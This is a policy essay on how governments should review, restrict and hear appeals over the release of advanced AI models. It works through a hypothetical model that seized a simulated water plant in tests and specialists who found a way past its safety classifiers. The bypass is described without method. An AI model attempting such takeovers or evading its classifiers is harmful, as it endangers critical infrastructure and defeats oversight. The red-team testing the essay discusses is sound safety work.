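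The simplest improvement would be to publish the reasons for a decision, except those that are secret. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* urged the Commerce Department to explain what threat Anthropic's models pose and what would remove it. A list of required fixes is more useful to a developer than a right to appeal a letter it doesn't understand.

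### Two proposals

De Mooy wants every pre-release review to end in one of five ways:

- the developer may proceed;
- it may proceed with conditions;
- it may release the model only to a limited group;
- it must wait for a fixed time while reviewers gather more evidence;
- the government restricts the model under a legal power that it names.

The government would explain its decision in writing, citing published standards, and tell a restricted developer how to get the restriction lifted. The developer could appeal to another government authority. The closed list would have helped OpenAI in June, because officials would have had to record their request as a limited release or a fixed delay and give their reasons.

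Other regulated companies are less well protected than De Mooy suggests in calling these the minimum rights that companies have in every other regulated field, including export controls. Export-control appeals stay within the Commerce Department, and a drug company's first appeal stays within the FDA. The NTSB is a better precedent for an appeal to another authority, and it has its own technical staff.

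Anthropic suggests that an agency should have to go to court to block a release. In an emergency, the agency could restrict a model immediately, but the restriction would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. Developers could challenge any restriction through expedited judicial review. The agency would also have to apply the same standard to all models of similar ability.

The equal-treatment rule in Anthropic's framework would have mattered in the Fable 5 case. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking ability. Under the rule, Anthropic could have demanded a technical reason for the difference. Anthropic had an interest in such limits when it published the framework in June, but they would also protect its competitors.

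The two proposals work well together. De Mooy's procedure would resolve most disputes before anyone needed a lawyer, while Anthropic's would make emergency restrictions temporary without the developer having to win a lawsuit. Both also need a rule on finality. US and British officials had reviewed Fable 5 before its launch, according to CEPA, a policy institute. After such a review, the government should have to point to new evidence, such as a jailbreak the reviewers hadn't seen, before it restricts the model.

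### Release by default

If the review deadline passed without a legal restriction, De Mooy would let the developer release the model, so a slow or understaffed agency couldn't block it by doing nothing. A drug's first trials follow a similar rule, but a general release reaches many more people than a trial.

Whether more time is worthwhile depends on what the reviewers have already found. An extension is worth its cost if

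p × f × H > c × t

where p is the probability that the model has a serious undiscovered danger, f the chance that the extra time reveals it, H the harm this would prevent, c the daily cost of delay and t the number of extra days.

Suppose two more weeks of review would cost $10 million a day, or $140 million, and would have a 25 percent chance of revealing a danger if there is one. If the reviewers have found nothing and put the probability of a danger, p, at 1 percent, the extension is worthwhile only if it could prevent more than $56 billion of harm. If they have found a specific warning sign that raises p to 20 percent, the figure falls to $2.8 billion. These numbers are invented, and nobody can estimate p very accurately, but they show why an unexplained worry shouldn't justify as long a delay as a successful attack in a test.

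The harm also depends on how the developer releases the model. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, which limits the damage from a mistake, but it can't recall published weights.

The default should therefore depend on the kind of release. A hosted model could go ahead when time runs out unless reviewers have described a specific danger in writing, in which case they would get one extension. A model with downloadable weights should stay unreleased until officials decide. To prevent endless delay, the case could go automatically to a technical panel with its own deadline if officials miss theirs. In both cases, the clock should stop while the developer withholds information or access the reviewers need.

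Release by default could also encourage bad decisions. Officials who are still unsure on the last day may invent a weak objection to prevent automatic release. The FDA's deadlines led to a rush of approvals, but AI review deadlines could just as easily lead to a rush of restrictions.

### A model restricted on day 26

Suppose a developer gives the government access to a hosted model called Plover on March 1, 2027, for a 30-day review. On day 26, testers report that Plover took control of a simulated water-treatment plant in 3 of 40 attempts. Officials tell the developer to offer Plover only to 20 utilities. The developer objects that the testers had switched off classifiers that would have blocked the attack in the public version.

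Under the voluntary scheme, the company could ignore the officials and release Plover to everyone. But if the Commerce Department responded with an export-control letter that day, the company would have until May 10 to appeal to the under secretary, and the restriction would apply in the meantime. A procedure that combined the two proposals with a technical panel could work like this:

| Day | What happens |
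|---|---|
| 26 | Officials give written reasons and show the records of the three attacks to cleared company staff |
| 28 | The company repeats the 40 attempts with the classifiers on, and none succeeds |
| 30 | A senior official from outside the review team keeps the restriction and sends the case to a panel |
| 31–37 | Three independent specialists try to get past the classifiers |
| 38 | The panel reports one method that works, and the company blocks it |
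| 40 | The panel confirms the repair, and officials allow general release |
| 54 | If there had been no agreement, the restriction would have lapsed unless a court had upheld it |

The official is right not to lift the restriction on day 30. Forty attempts without a success are still compatible with a success rate of about 7 percent, and an attacker would look for a way around the classifiers instead of repeating the same attempts.

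The dispute delays general release by about ten days. Earlier notice could have prevented most of that delay, so reviewers should share provisional findings by, say, day 20. The company's objection would have been much weaker if it had planned to publish the weights, because anyone who downloaded the model could run it without the classifiers.

If the case did reach a court, the judge could ask whether officials had the legal power to restrict Plover, had given the company a fair chance to respond, and had a good reason for any disagreement with the panel. The judge would not need to repeat the panel's work.

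### Who may appeal an approval?

A developer will appeal a restriction because it loses money every day the restriction is in place, but it won't appeal a mistaken approval. The people who would suffer from that mistake may not know they are at risk until the model has done harm.

Someone who challenges an approval in an American court must normally show a specific injury. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a case brought by anti-abortion doctors against the FDA's relaxed rules for the drug mifepristone, because the doctors hadn't shown that the rules harmed them. Nuclear law lets people living near a proposed plant ask for a hearing, but they have to act early. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that Texas could not challenge a licence for a nuclear-waste storage site in the state, because Texas had not become a party to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's proceedings.

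A hospital worried about cyberattacks would struggle to meet either requirement. It could not easily prove that a particular model would harm it, and it might not learn about a secret review until the model was on sale.

Reviewers inside the agency are better placed to object. In 2016 Ellis Unger, a senior FDA official, formally appealed his superior's decision to approve eteplirsen, another Sarepta drug. The commissioner let the approval stand, but he had to consider the objection first. The law Congress passed after the 737 MAX crashes likewise lets FAA certification staff, as well as manufacturers, appeal findings about whether a design complies.

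After approving a model, an AI agency could allow two days for an appeal by any member of the review team or by an independent evaluator whose warning officials had rejected. A senior official would have to answer the appeal before the developer could release the model. Rival developers would also know enough to object, but they would profit from delaying a competitor, so the agency should let them submit evidence without giving them the power to delay the release.
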